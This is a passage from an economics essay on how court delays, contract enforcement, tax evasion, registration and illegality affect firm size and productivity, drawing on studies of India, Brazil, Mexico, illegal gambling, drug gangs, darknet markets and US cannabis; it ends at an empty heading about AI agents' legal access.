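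Custom-made parts create a further problem. A workshop that cuts metal legs to fit one company's tables cannot sell them to anyone else, so the company can refuse to pay the agreed price once the legs are made. The workshop can also use cheaper metal, knowing that the company has no time to find another supplier. Without a court to settle such disputes, the company may make the legs itself, buy worse ones from a relative, or redesign the table to use standard legs, all of which raise its costs.

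In *Misallocation in the Market for Inputs*, Boehm and Oberfield (2020) looked for these responses among Indian factories. They cite a World Bank ranking that placed India 172nd of 190 countries for contract enforcement, but some Indian courts are much slower than others. The average pending civil case was less than a year old in the High Courts serving Goa and Sikkim, and about four and a half years old in those serving Uttar Pradesh and West Bengal.

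For each additional year of court delay, materials' share of total cost fell by 1.67 percentage points more in industries that rely on custom-made inputs than in industries that use standard ones. This difference amounts to about 6 points between the fastest and slowest courts. Where courts were slow, factories also bought a larger share of standard inputs, and those in industries that depend on custom-made inputs carried out more steps of production themselves.

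A state's courts may be slow for reasons that also affect its factories, so Boehm and Oberfield used the age of each High Court to predict how slow it was. Old courts have built up large backlogs, while the courts created when India divided a state started with none. Most of these divisions followed ethnic or linguistic movements and had little to do with what factories buy. The results were similar or slightly stronger. New states may differ from old ones in other ways, but the researchers argue that the likeliest differences, such as greater poverty, would hide an effect of courts rather than create a false one.

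They then used a model of the manufacturing sector to estimate the effect of faster courts on productivity. If every state's courts were as quick as the quickest, productivity would rise by about 4 percent in the average state and 8 percent in the states with the slowest courts. Court delay explains only part of the difficulty in buying custom-made inputs. Halving that difficulty, whatever its cause, would raise productivity by 7.1 percent on average and by more than 20 percent in the worst-affected state.

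These effects are large for a whole manufacturing sector but small next to the productivity gap. An 8 percent gain would lift a firm from half the formal level of output per worker to 54 percent. The data cover only formal factories, most with more than twenty workers. A firm that can't use a court at all could lose more than one that has to wait four years. But a small informal workshop that buys standard planks and nails needs a court less than a factory that orders special parts.

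### Faster courts for lenders

Courts also enforce loan contracts, for which India provides a clearer experiment. In 1985, 40 percent of the asset-liquidation cases in India's high courts had been pending for more than eight years. A 1993 law created debt recovery tribunals for banks. Under its original terms, a borrower had thirty days to respond to a summons. A borrower who lost could appeal only after depositing 75 percent of the award, and tribunal officers could seize and sell property.

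The tribunals at first accepted only claims above 1 million rupees (about $20,000), and they opened in different states at different times. In *Legal Reform and Loan Repayment*, Visaria (2006) used both facts to measure the tribunals' effect on borrowers from a large private bank. She compared loans that had more than 1 million rupees overdue to other loans, before and after a tribunal opened in the state. The timing was partly accidental, because a 1995 Delhi High Court ruling against the law stopped new tribunals from opening until the Supreme Court intervened a year later.

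Tribunals reduced late payment by 3 to 11 percent. Borrowers were also more likely to pay on time after a tribunal opened than they had been earlier on the same loan, an improvement the bank cannot have achieved by choosing better borrowers. The bank charged interest rates 1.4 to 2 percentage points lower on new loans than on comparable older ones.

Loans can become cheaper at one bank while some borrowers get less credit. Von Lilienfeld-Toal, Mookherjee and Visaria (2012), in *The Distributive Impact of Reforms in Credit Enforcement*, point out that the usual case for stronger enforcement assumes that lenders can always find more money to lend. If the supply is limited, wealthy borrowers, who have more for a court to seize, can promise to repay more and so take larger loans, leaving small borrowers with less credit or higher borrowing costs. The researchers found evidence that the tribunals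 had this effect in a panel of Indian firms. An informal workshop, whose debts were far below 1 million rupees, would then have gained nothing directly from a tribunal and might have lost some of its credit.

Research on Brazil by Ponticelli and Alencar reaches a more favorable conclusion. In 2005 Brazil strengthened the rights of secured creditors, who hold a claim on particular assets, when a firm goes bankrupt. Such rights are worth more where judges enforce them quickly. They found that secured lending, investment and output rose more after the reform in municipalities with less congested courts. The comparison shows that courts matter to firms with assets and bank loans, but not that firms without assets or loans benefit.

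Special courts may not stay fast either. DAKSH, an Indian organization that studies the justice system, reports that by 2025 the country's 39 debt tribunals had more than 215,000 pending cases and rarely met their legal limit of 180 days.

### Why few firms sue

The obvious objection is that small firms hardly ever go to court, even when they are registered. Informal owners also rarely name the legal system as their main obstacle, and far more complain about finance. If courts mattered much to these firms, one would expect more lawsuits and complaints.

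Lawsuits were less rare in Eastern Europe than the objection assumes. About 58 percent of the manufacturers had been in a dispute with a trading partner, and 40 percent of those had used a court in the latest one. But these firms had at least seven workers, and even among them, 61 percent of managers in Poland, Slovakia and Romania said they always or almost always settled disputes without a third party. Firms that sue a trading partner usually stop doing business with it. In Poland, 98 percent of disputes that went to court ended the relationship, compared with 78 percent of the others.

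The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of what courts do, because a court can change behavior without hearing a case. Imagine 100 customers who each owe a shop $100. Without a court, 30 of them would not pay. If a court would certainly make them pay, perhaps only two would still refuse, and the shop would sue both. A survey would find two lawsuits, but the court would also have led the other 28 to pay $2,800. Lawsuits could be just as rare for other reasons.

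| Situation | Sales on credit to strangers | Unpaid bills | Lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts work, so most customers pay | many | few | few |
| Courts are useless, but sellers still give credit | many | many | few |
| Courts are useless, so sellers demand cash | few | few | few |

Researchers have to look at credit and payment to tell these situations apart. If courts deter default, sellers with access to them should give more credit, mainly to new customers, and borrowers should pay sooner when enforcement improves, even if nobody has sued them. The evidence from Eastern Europe and Visaria's loans fits this pattern. In Romania, for example, managers had the most faith in the courts, with 87 percent saying they could use them, but those who had been in a dispute were the least likely to have gone to court over it.

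Owners' complaints have a similar weakness. An owner who sells only for cash has no unpaid bills to complain about and may never think about the orders lost as a result. An owner whose suppliers refuse credit will probably call the problem a lack of finance.

But the threat of a lawsuit deters a buyer only if it is believable, and for very small firms it often isn't. If it costs the seller 70 to recover 60, the seller won't sue, and the buyer knows it. The required δ then returns to 0.91, its value without a court. A shop in the Malawi experiment earned about $150 a month, and its owner would be unlikely to hire a lawyer over a $20 debt. For firms of that size, the small number of lawsuits probably does mean that courts matter little, whether or not the firm has registered.

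Registration may also change an owner's access to courts less than it seems. In many countries, the owner of an unregistered business can sue in their own name. The greater difficulty may be proving a debt without invoices or a written contract, or having to show a judge accounts that reveal unpaid taxes. The studies of courts and firms described here do not compare similar registered and unregistered firms, so they cannot show how much access informal owners lack. The registration experiments give indirect evidence for the smallest firms, since the certificate did not noticeably raise the Malawian shops' sales in almost three years, whatever legal standing it gave them.

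## What evasion saves and what hiding costs

Avoiding tax can leave the owner of an informal firm better off even if the firm produces less per worker. But the saving lasts only as long as officials overlook or tolerate the firm, and hiding from them can keep the firm small.

### What an owner gains from evasion

Informal owners estimate that firms like theirs evade about 75 percent of their taxes. In the earlier tax model, with α = 0.6, evading that much would cut the payroll tax from 30 to 7.5 percent and the revenue tax from 20 to 5 percent. The firm would then make about twice the profit it would if it paid in full, with about two and a half times as many workers and 30 percent less value added per worker. The model leaves out fines and bribes, so it overstates the gain.

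Many small firms save much less by evading tax because they would owe little. In the Malawi experiment, the 2 percent sales tax would have cost the firms that were also invited to the bank session about $16 a month, or 70 percent of their gain in profit. Unsurprisingly, few owners wanted a tax number.

Owners who evade taxes may have to pay fines or bribes instead. A review published by IZA, a German institute for labor economics, describes a survey of firms in 65 municipalities in Bolivia, Brazil, Honduras, Nicaragua and Peru. When asked for the most important benefit of being formal, 29 percent of firms named avoiding fines or bribes. Another 14 percent named expansion or new customers, 8 percent credit, and only 1.5 percent access to courts. The most common answer, at 47 percent, was complying with the law, though some owners may have said this because it sounded respectable.

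### How hiding keeps firms small

A larger firm is easier to find, and an inspector can collect a larger fine or bribe from it. Much of what attracts customers, such as a sign on a main road or an advertisement, also attracts officials. In Sri Lanka, firms advertised more after they registered, as one would expect if some owners had been avoiding officials' attention.

Being small does not by itself lower a firm's output per worker, and in the tax model it raises output per worker. Hiding lowers productivity when it stops an owner from using something that is profitable only at a larger scale, such as an expensive machine.

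Suppose inspectors overlook workshops with up to eight workers and close any larger workshop that has not registered. Each worker earns $1,000 a year and adds $1,500 of value, or $2,000 with a planing machine that costs $6,000 a year. Registered workshops pay 20 percent of their value added in tax.

| Workshop | Value added per worker | Tax | Owner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregistered, 8 workers, no machine | $1,500 | none | $4,000 |
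| Registered, 16 workers, with machine | $2,000 | $6,400 | $3,600 |
| Registered, 20 workers, with machine | $2,000 | $8,000 | $6,000 |

An owner with enough customers for 20 workers registers. One with enough customers for 16 stays hidden and earns $400 more than by registering, although a registered workshop would have added $32,000 of value instead of $12,000. Hiding causes this owner's low productivity. An owner with customers for only eight workers gives up nothing by hiding, since the machine would not pay for itself at that size.

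*The Informal Sector* (de Paula and Scheinkman, 2007) models a similar trade-off. Informal firms pay no tax, but they face a limit on their size and a higher cost of capital. The model predicts that informal firms will be smaller and use less capital per worker, and a survey of more than 48,000 small Brazilian firms supports this. But the same pattern could appear if less able owners are more likely to stay informal, since they would also run smaller workshops with fewer machines.

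Hiding probably matters little to the smallest firms. The bed maker in Madagascar displayed his stock along the street, and the furniture maker in Busia had registered with the municipal council, so neither was hiding from local officials. Some large informal firms also manage to grow without attracting inspectors. In McKenzie and Sakho's study of Bolivia, as IZA describes it, registering for tax raised profits for mid-sized firms but lowered them for small and large ones. Small firms had too little use for tax receipts to gain from registering. Owners of large informal firms were often more able than owners of formal firms of the same size, and had already found customers without offering receipts. The firms that hiding holds back most are therefore probably mid-sized, with enough customers to grow but no reliable way to avoid inspection.

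### The tax credit that informal suppliers cannot offer

Even if no inspector ever comes, an informal firm may lose registered customers, because it cannot give them the invoice they need to claim a credit for value-added tax.

Suppose the tax rate is 20 percent. A sawmill buys logs from a registered supplier for $50 plus $10 of tax, and registered sawmills sell the finished planks for $100 plus $20 of tax. A registered furniture factory pays a registered sawmill $120 but gets $20 back, so it will pay an unregistered sawmill no more than $100. A household gets nothing back, so it will pay either sawmill up to $120. The unregistered sawmill also cannot reclaim the tax on its logs, so they cost it $60.

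| Customers | Registered sawmill earns | Unregistered sawmill earns |
|---|---|---|
| Registered firms | $50 | $40 |
| Households and unregistered firms | $50 | $60 |

The sawmill loses $10 by staying unregistered if its customers are registered and gains $10 if they are not. The same applies to its suppliers, since a registered sawmill will pay an unregistered logger at most $50 for the logs, while an unregistered sawmill will pay up to $60. Unregistered firms therefore have a reason to trade with each other, and a firm whose customers are all registered has a reason to register too.

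De Paula and Scheinkman conclude that when the authorities tolerate informal firms at one stage of production, firms at the stages before and after it also evade more tax. In their Brazilian data, firms were more likely to be formal if their suppliers and customers were. Ulyssea and colleagues report that stricter enforcement against a firm's suppliers or customers also made the firm more likely to be formal.

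De Paula and Scheinkman found that the link between trading partners disappears in Brazilian sectors outside the credit system. This is strong evidence that the tax credit matters. Firms in a prosperous district may buy from each other and also be more likely to register, whatever the tax rules, but if prosperity explained the link, it should have remained in those sectors. The evidence is not as good as an experiment, because the sectors may differ in other ways and firms choose their trading partners.

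The chain of credits ends with households, which have no reason to ask for an invoice. Ulyssea and colleagues cite research by Naritomi on a Brazilian program that created similar incentives for sales to consumers. Firms then reported substantially more revenue, so even registered shops had been hiding some of their sales.

The tax credit can explain only a modest part of the productivity gap. In the example, the unregistered sawmill adds 20 percent less value than a registered one when both sell to the factory. The larger loss may be that it never tries to win such customers, and so never grows large enough for better machines to be profitable.

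### Inspections, fee waivers and tax cuts

If owners stay informal because evasion pays, inspections and lower taxes should persuade more of them to register than information or free registration would. An experiment by Andrade and colleagues in Belo Horizonte, a large city in southeastern Brazil, tested information, free registration and inspections. According to IZA, the first two had no effect, but an additional inspector visit raised registration by 21 to 27 percentage points among firms that received one because of the random assignment.

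At that rate, a city needs four or five inspections for each additional firm that registers. Inspections also had no effect on neighboring firms, so the city cannot expect a few visits to get a whole street to register. This is consistent with the evidence on value-added tax, because a firm's neighbors are often its competitors rather than its suppliers or customers.

The firms in Belo Horizonte did not seem to benefit from registering, which makes sense if many of their owners had stayed informal because it was more profitable. The rise in registration is also weak evidence of higher productivity, because an owner can pay for a license, carry on as before and end up with less money. IZA suggests that society might still gain if the extra tax revenue exceeds the cost of the inspections.

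A government can also reduce the gain from evasion by cutting taxes. Rocha and colleagues studied a Brazilian program for entrepreneurs with at most one employee, which first removed the cost of registering and later also cut taxes substantially. Ulyssea and colleagues report that removing the registration cost had no effect on formalization, while the tax cut increased it by about 11 percent. The increase came from existing informal businesses registering, not from new businesses or better survival among those already registered. Because the two changes came at different times, the study can separate the effects of taxes and fees better than the research on SIMPLES could.

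Tax cuts are an expensive way to get firms to register, because firms that already pay get the lower rate too. Suppose 100 registered firms each pay $100 and the government halves the tax. If the number of registered firms rises to 111, revenue falls from $10,000 to $5,550. Ulyssea and colleagues conclude that such policies typically lose too much revenue to be cost-effective, and that enforcement has produced the largest increases in formalization.

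### Registered firms that hire off the books

A registered firm that hires some workers off the books pays no payroll tax on them, but it keeps its business bank account and can still give customers tax receipts and sue them in its own name. Firms lose access to banks and courts mainly by not registering, and many firms that break other rules keep it.

Formal firms commonly evade the law by hiring workers off the books. *Labor Market Regulation and Informality*, a paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, reports that these workers make up 40 percent of informal employment in Brazil and 56 percent in Mexico. In Peru, according to research by Cisneros-Acevedo, lower import tariffs drove the least productive informal firms out of business. But the competition also led formal firms to cut costs by hiring more people off the books, and informality rose overall.

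Hiring off the books may save a firm less than the payroll tax, because workers value formal jobs. Ulyssea and colleagues cite an estimate by Finamor that an informal employee would give up 18.7 percent of earnings to have the same job formally. Someone who earns $100 off the books would therefore accept about $81 in a formal job. With a 30 percent payroll tax, that worker would cost the firm about $106, so hiring off the books saves about 5 percent. The saving is larger if a minimum wage prevents the firm from paying $81, or if the worker has too few alternatives to demand higher pay for an informal job.

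Mexico's labor ministry has inspected workplaces at random, so researchers can measure what happens when hiding workers becomes harder. Samaniego de la Parra and Bujanda studied nearly half a million of these inspections. Ulyssea and colleagues report that one year after a firm's first inspection, its formal employment was 11 percent lower than in comparable uninspected firms. The difference later settled at 15 percent.

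Inspections against informal hiring reduced formal employment. They led firms to put some hidden workers on the books, which raised formalization within firms by 6 percentage points, but more informal workers also became unemployed and more formal employees left for other jobs. A firm that relies on cheap hidden labor may have to shrink when that labor becomes expensive, and it then needs fewer formal workers too.

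The 15 percent fall applies only to the inspected firms. Employees who moved to other registered firms still have formal jobs, so the effect on the whole economy was probably smaller. A Brazilian study that IZA cites found that formal employment rose and informal employment fell after labor inspections increased. Both findings could be correct if enough workers who leave inspected firms find formal work elsewhere.

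Persuasion can also work, at least with willing employers. In the Côte d'Ivoire trial, whose firms had chosen to take part, Fietz and colleagues found that light business consulting raised compliance with the minimum wage by 12 percentage points and the use of written contracts by 7 points. The cost to the firms was moderate. Employers may have weighed the costs and benefits of formalizing each worker separately and formalized only some.

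Some of the apparent wage increase may have been money that workers already received. If an employer had recorded $80 of a worker's pay and handed over another $30 in cash, recording all $110 could lift the official wage above the minimum without changing the worker's income. Fietz and colleagues suggest that firms partly formalized such payments. In a companion paper, Lakemann, Beber and colleagues (2024) found only small effects on the businesses 6 and 18 months after the program. The trial therefore offers little evidence that better contracts make a firm more productive.

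### What enforcement does to the whole economy

Enforcement can raise a country's productivity even if no firm becomes more productive, because workers move between firms. In the tax model, the last worker hired adds output worth one wage in an untaxed firm and 1.3/0.8 (about 1.63) wages in a taxed one. If a worker moves from the untaxed firm to the taxed one, total output rises by about 0.63 wages, even though both firms have the same technology. The gain is larger if the taxed firm also has better machines or a more capable owner.

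Action against off-the-books hiring can instead lead some registered firms to stop registering. In the earlier illustration of Ulyssea's model, a registered firm hides four workers, who cost it 4.4 wages instead of the 5.2 it would pay to employ them legally. If the firm has 20 workers, its decision to hire another depends on the cost of a legal worker, so stopping it from hiding workers lowers its profit by 0.8 wages without changing that decision. But a firm that gains less than 0.8 wages from being registered then has a reason to stop registering. Ulyssea finds that, because registered firms can hire off the books, the number of informal firms and the number of informal workers need not move in the same direction when policy changes.

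The Mexican inspections reduced employment by more than this simple account implies. Employers may use informal jobs to try out new workers, in which case losing those jobs would make all hiring more expensive.

In a 2020 review, Ulyssea recommends stricter enforcement against unregistered firms but not against off-the-books hiring. According to the review, action against unregistered firms substantially raises total factor productivity and output without necessarily raising unemployment. In the model of Brazil in Corbellini's *The Effects of Tax Enforcement on Average Firm Size and Aggregate Productivity* (2025), stricter tax enforcement changes productivity in two ways. Some of the less productive owners give up their businesses, and fewer of the remaining owners run informal firms, where a higher risk of detection discourages growth.

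Economists disagree about whether stricter enforcement makes people better off. *Wages and Informality in Developing Countries* (Meghir, Narita and Robin, 2015) finds that it would raise wages, output and welfare in Brazil without increasing unemployment. In its model, workers search for jobs, and equally productive firms can be formal or informal. Enforcement moves workers to more productive employers and makes formal firms compete harder for them. In Ulyssea's model, firms must pay to enter the formal sector and comply with its rules. These costs can exceed the gain in output, leaving people with less to consume even though output rises. Both sets of results come from simulations of Brazil, not from data on an actual campaign against informal firms.

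The clearest losers from enforcement are the owners and workers whose firms close. Inspectors cannot easily tell owners who could afford the taxes from those whose firms would not survive them, and Ulyssea estimates that nearly half of Brazil's informal firms would not survive. If enforcement closes a workshop whose employees earn $100 a month, a worker who spends six months unemployed and then finds a formal job at $200 makes up the loss in another six months. But if half of the workers find such jobs and the rest find nothing, average earnings are no higher than before, and half of the workers earn nothing.

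Informal jobs can also absorb people who lose formal ones. Ponczek and Ulyssea, cited by Ulyssea and colleagues, studied Brazil's trade liberalization and found that informality rose more in regions with weak enforcement, but unemployment did not rise there. Formal plants in those regions were also more likely to survive, probably because they could hire off the books. Dix-Carneiro and colleagues nevertheless estimate that welfare is higher with strong enforcement, even though unemployment is higher too. Their estimate compares whole economies, so someone who loses a livelihood may not share in the gain. Ulyssea's review leaves open how much people lose while workers are still moving to new jobs, and those losses could determine whether enforcement does more good than harm.

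## Businesses whose product is illegal

Illegal businesses show more directly than unregistered ones what a business loses without the law's protection. An unregistered workshop is only partly outside the law, because its owner can often sue in their own name, borrow against a house and register if business improves. A heroin dealer cannot register or get a court to make customers pay.

The state refuses to enforce the contracts of businesses that sell illegal products, and it also tries to arrest their owners and seize their assets. Brooks (2020), in *Black Markets and the Exchange Structure*, argues that the law restrains such trade mainly by making the exchange void or unenforceable, and punishes the people involved only afterward, if at all. The evidence on illegal businesses suggests that the state's pursuit of owners and assets matters at least as much.

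Illegal businesses are hard to compare with lawful ones because people who go into a forbidden trade differ from other owners, and there is seldom a lawful business selling the same thing in the same city. Most of the evidence therefore covers the size and lifespan of illegal businesses rather than their output per worker.

### Why illegal businesses tend to be small

Reuter (1985), in *The Organization of Illegal Markets*, starts from the effects of banning a trade: courts will not enforce its contracts, the police can seize its assets, and everyone involved risks arrest. He also assumes that the police usually let a minor participant go free in return for information about a more important one, which makes anyone who knows about the business a danger to its owner.

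Employees are especially dangerous because they know about future deals as well as past ones. A heroin wholesaler may hide his name from the workers who dilute the drug, and wait until the evening of a meeting to tell those who must meet him where to go. High wages can buy loyalty but raise his costs. He can frighten employees into silence, but he will sometimes punish an innocent one, and workers want extra pay for that risk. Relatives may be loyal without threats, but he has a limited number of them.

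Each additional worker also increases the others' risk of arrest, because any of them might inform. Suppose each colleague has a 2 percent chance per year of informing on the others, and that informing always leads to their arrest. A worker with 4 colleagues then has about an 8 percent chance of being arrested each year, and a worker with 50 has about a 64 percent chance. If an arrest costs a worker $50,000, the extra pay needed to cover the risk is about $4,000 a year in the small group and $32,000 in the large one. A large workplace that would be efficient if it were legal may therefore be too expensive to staff.

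An owner who cannot use the courts relies on repeat business to keep partners honest, as many lawful firms do. But a partner who may soon be in prison has less future business to lose by cheating. Threats can settle some disputes, though hiring people to make them costs money and attracts the police.

Illegal businesses struggle to get outside credit. Written accounts are evidence against the owner, so the business keeps few, and no reputable auditor would check them. No court will help a lender seize a drug importer's collateral after a default, so the lender would have to hold it from the start, and the importer could not use it. The lender also has to lend to a person rather than to a company that would survive that person's death or imprisonment. Reuter thinks these limits on credit may be the most important influence on illegal markets, because they leave a business to grow only out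 of its own profits. This is a serious obstacle for a gambling business with modest profits, but a minor one for a heroin importer, who may double his capital in one successful deal.

Advertising would help the police identify the most important illegal businesses. An owner can label the product, but no court will stop a rival from copying the label. Customers are therefore loyal to the seller they know rather than to the business behind the seller. A loan shark can scare a borrower by saying whose money it is, but the borrower can then give that name to the police.

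An illegal business is hard to sell or pass on. Its value lies mostly in the owner's contacts and reputation, so it seldom outlives the owner's career, which prison or murder may cut short. An owner close to retirement therefore has a reason to move profits into lawful assets that heirs can keep.

Much of this argument depends on the police rather than the courts. The table gives an estimate of what would change if the police stopped pursuing a trade but the courts still refused to enforce its contracts.

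| Handicap | Without police pursuit |
|---|---|
| Employees may inform | disappears |
| The owner cannot advertise | mostly disappears, though rivals could still copy the brand |
| There are no audited books | eases, because records are no longer evidence of a crime |
| Lenders cannot enforce a claim on collateral | remains |
| Partners can break contracts | remains |

The authorities pursue most informal firms much less aggressively than they pursue heroin dealers, so Reuter's argument exaggerates what these firms lose. He claims only that a ban makes businesses smaller than they would be if legal, and he says it is impossible to put a number on each factor.

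### Gambling and loansharking in New York

Reuter based the theory on research he did with Jonathan Rubinstein for the National Institute of Justice's *Illegal Gambling in New York* (1982). They used financial records police had seized in raids between 1965 and 1977, and interviewed officers and informants. Officials had claimed since the 1950s that the Mafia controlled illegal gambling. If they were right, a few large businesses should have been making high profits.

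In the numbers game, a private lottery, customers bet on a number of up to three digits. Collectors took the bets, middlemen called controllers passed them on, and a "bank" covered the winnings. The average bank in the sample took about $2 million a year in bets and made a gross profit of about $100,000. After estimated wages, rent and other costs, the owner would have kept $52,500. Mafia-linked banks were somewhat larger than the others but lost money as a group.

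Some bookmakers handled $1 million a week but rarely had as many as five clerks. A well-run business could expect to keep only 0.5 to 1 percent of the bets. A police list from 1967 named 58 operations, none with more than a tenth of the total. When 12 to 15 major bookmakers agreed to offer worse odds on baseball, their customers found others who still offered the old terms, and the agreement collapsed within three weeks.

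The records also give some idea of the cost of operating without courts and banks. Controllers owed their numbers banks 2.8 times an average day's bets, and some of these debts went unpaid for months. A numbers bank that took $10,000 a day could lose $20,000 in one day if a popular number won, so it needed reserves that it could not easily borrow.

Bookmakers did borrow, often from loansharks, but the loans were expensive, at 1 to 3 percent a week. A bookmaker who handled $5 million a year in bets and kept 1 percent as profit would make $50,000. A $50,000 loan at the lowest of these rates would cost $26,000 a year in interest, more than half of that profit. Most loansharks required some tangible collateral, so they did not have to rely on violence to collect.

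This is good evidence against a Mafia monopoly, but weaker evidence that the ban made these businesses small. Police raids may have missed the best-protected operations. Betting also needs little equipment, so many bookmakers might have stayed small even if betting had been legal. State lotteries are far larger than the numbers banks and sell almost the same product, but governments usually protect them from competition.

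### High prices and dangerous work

The numbers banks were small, but they did not have low value added per worker. After rent and supplies, the average bank added about $90,000 of value. Shared among the owner, a manager and two clerks, that is $22,500 each, at a time when a clerk in such a bank earned about $7,800 a year. (The calculation leaves out collectors and controllers, who received their own share of the bets.)

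An illegal business can earn a lot from inefficient work because its prices include a payment for risk. Reuter and Mark Kleiman, a drug policy scholar, argued in 1986 that drug prices compensate distributors for the danger of prison and violence. Reuter notes that heroin may sell for as much as 100 times its price where it is produced, and that most of the cost of illegal goods is payment to the people who handle them, mainly for taking risks.

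Suppose each worker in a lawful delivery business delivers 1,000 packages a year and adds $20,000 of value, or $20 per package. In an illegal business, secrecy limits each worker to 200 packages a year, and nobody will do the job for less than $40,000, so each package must bring in $200. The illegal business has twice the value added per worker, though each worker delivers a fifth as many packages.

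Value added per worker is therefore a poor measure of the penalty for an illegal business, because the ban lowers efficiency but also raises the price. The illegal business can charge $200 only because the ban keeps out lawful competitors who would charge $20. An informal baker competes with registered bakeries that sell the same bread, so the baker cannot pass the cost of hiding on to customers and has to accept a lower income.

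Levitt and Venkatesh (2000), in *An Economic Analysis of a Drug-Selling Gang's Finances*, used the accounts of a Chicago gang to find out who received the money. Members earned somewhat more on average than they could have in lawful jobs, but not nearly enough to make up for the danger. Someone who stayed active for all four years covered by the accounts had about a one in four chance of being killed. The local leader made roughly $50,000 to $130,000 a year, while the foot soldiers who sold drugs on the street typically earned less than the federal minimum wage.

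These wages are a problem for the risk-premium argument, because the people in the most danger earned the least. A seller who accepted a 7 percent annual chance of death for an extra $5,000 a year would be valuing his life at only about $71,000. Levitt and Venkatesh conclude that members worked mainly for the chance to rise to a well-paid position, and they doubt that economic motives alone can explain why people joined. High drug prices can therefore coexist with very low pay for the lowest-ranking members.

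Fighting with other gangs was also expensive. It kept customers away, and both the price and the quantity of drugs sold fell by 20 to 30 percent, so revenue fell by about 36 to 51 percent. The gang sometimes sold drugs for less than they cost to supply. A lawful shop may also cut its prices to fight a competitor, but it can call the police if the competitor attacks its staff.

Rodgers (2017), in *Why do drug dealers still live with their moms?*, found that people in the drug trade in Managua, Nicaragua, earned much more than the local median wage. He attributes the contrast with Chicago partly to Managua's labor market and partly to its less centralized drug trade.

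The Chicago gang also had paid ranks and kept written accounts for years, so fear of leaving evidence does not always stop an illegal business from keeping books. But the gang could not have used those accounts to get a bank loan, because no auditor would have confirmed them.

### Large criminal organizations

Mexican drug cartels are far larger than anything Reuter found in New York. Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope estimated in *Science* in 2023 that the cartels had between 160,000 and 185,000 members. They used a model to infer membership and recruitment from recorded killings, disappearances and arrests. They assumed there were about 150 separate groups, which gives an average of nearly 1,200 members each. The total depends heavily on the model, and it does not distinguish members who work under one management from those in loosely allied local crews. Even so, it is hard to believe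 that the estimate is so far off that the cartels are as small as the businesses Reuter found in New York.

Reuter allowed for exceptions. If one police force has sole authority over a trade, it can sell protection to one business and close down the others. If several agencies can make arrests, none can promise protection, and a large operation attracts the attention of the agencies it has not paid. In 1950 only the city police enforced the gambling laws in New York, but by 1970 at least three other agencies could investigate.

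Reuter and Tonry (2020), in *Organized Crime*, also explain the exceptions by the role of the state. Mexican traffickers had long-standing arrangements with officials under the Partido Revolucionario Institucional, which governed for most of the twentieth century. Those arrangements broke down when the party lost its hold on power, and since 2007 violent drug gangs have seemed beyond the government's control. The Netherlands is a main entry point for cocaine and heroin into Europe, yet its organized crime problem is modest, which they attribute to a well-run state.

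The explanation fits these cases, but it risks being circular if the main evidence that a state is weak is that it has powerful gangs. Human smuggling is a better test because it can be compared with other organized crime in the same place. Small, specialized groups smuggle people even across the border between the United States and Mexico, where large drug organizations operate, and in Sicily, where the Cosa Nostra is still active. So something about the trade must matter as well as the state.

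Large illegal organizations can also regain some of what the law denies them by dealing with lawful businesses. Several of the world's biggest banks have paid fines for knowingly handling money from illegal markets. Some motorcycle clubs are legally chartered and sue people who copy their symbols, even though many of their members are active criminals. Otherwise lawful businesses in Italy have also hired mafias to collect debts because they were faster and cheaper than the courts. How far an illegal business is cut off from banks and courts therefore depends on how far lawful firms refuse to help it.

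Reuter and Tonry think large enterprises are uncommon in illegal markets. They cite a United Nations estimate that organized crime, very broadly defined, takes in $900 billion a year, or 1.5 percent of the world's output, and they consider even that figure high.

### Online markets with escrow and ratings

Anonymous online drug markets have tried to replace the courts. Silk Road, the first to become well known, opened in 2011, and the FBI shut it down in 2013. The operator of such a market holds the buyer's payment in escrow until the goods arrive, and buyers rate sellers publicly. Escrow reduces what a seller can gain by sending nothing. Ratings give an honest seller a reputation to lose, even though nobody knows the seller's name.

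These tools let strangers trade and also let sellers advertise, which Reuter thought an illegal business could hardly do. But most sellers have stayed small. Computer security researchers Kyle Soska and Nicolas Christin tracked sales on many of these markets and reported in 2015 that about 70 percent of sellers never sold more than $1,000 worth. The top 1 percent accounted for about half of all sales.

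Escrow requires buyers to trust the market's operator instead of the seller, and no court supervises the operator either. Police pressure can destroy that trust before any arrest, because it lowers the value of the operator's future commissions. Suppose a market has sales of $10 million a month, charges a 5 percent commission and holds half a month's sales in escrow. The operator can earn $500,000 a month by staying honest or steal $5 million at once. With a monthly discount factor of 0.95, the future commissions are worth $9.5 million today, so the operator stays honest. If there is also a 10 percent chance each month that the police will close the site, the commissions are worth only about $2.9 million, and the operator does better by stealing the money.

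Such thefts have happened repeatedly. In 2015 the operators of Evolution, then one of the largest markets, disappeared with millions of dollars of their users' money. Ratings can also fail, because a seller who plans to quit can take a last round of orders and send nothing. Sellers may also post false reviews, and a cheated buyer cannot find out whom to sue.

### State-legal cannabis in the United States

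Cannabis businesses in the United States fall between the drug dealer and the lawful shop. Many states license them, and their owners can advertise within limits, hire openly and enforce at least some contracts in state courts. But Congress banned the drug nationally in 1970, and federal law governs much of banking and all of bankruptcy.

Banks can serve cannabis companies under guidance that the Treasury issued in 2014, but they must monitor each customer and keep filing suspicious activity reports. Several hundred banks and credit unions do so, but many others refuse. Between 2019 and 2022 the House of Representatives repeatedly passed bills to protect the banks, but the Senate passed none of them. Bankruptcy courts have generally turned cannabis companies away because a federal court cannot supervise a business that is committing a federal crime. A company that cannot pay its debts then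 has to rely on state procedures or private agreements, and its lenders charge more because of the added uncertainty.

In 1985 Reuter suggested that if marijuana were legalized, businesses resembling the tobacco companies might replace the small, unconnected sellers of the time. This has partly happened under partial legalization. Curaleaf, Trulieve and Green Thumb each had more than $1 billion in sales in 2024, despite restrictions on banking and bankruptcy. Ending most arrests and seizures was apparently enough for large companies to form, which suggests that police pursuit had done more than the lack of ordinary banking to keep sellers small. But these companies still cannot ship cannabis between states, so they have to grow it separately in each state where they sell it and lose some of the savings of a national business.

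Taxes may cost cannabis sellers more than restricted banking does. A federal rule, Section 280E, bars sellers of drugs in Schedules I and II, the most tightly controlled categories, from deducting ordinary business expenses. A shop that sells $1,000 of cannabis, pays $500 for its stock and spends $400 on rent and wages makes $100 before tax. Another kind of company with the same profit would pay 21 percent of it, or $21, in federal corporate tax. The cannabis shop can deduct the cost of its stock but not its rent and wages, so it pays 21 percent of $500, or $105, and loses $5 after tax.

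This rule does not apply to cannabis that moves to Schedule III. In December 2025 President Trump ordered his attorney general to complete the move as quickly as possible. Selling a Schedule III drug without federal authorization is also a crime, so rescheduling alone does not make a state-licensed shop legal under federal law, remove the banks' legal risk, or guarantee access to bankruptcy.

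## What legal access AI agents have now

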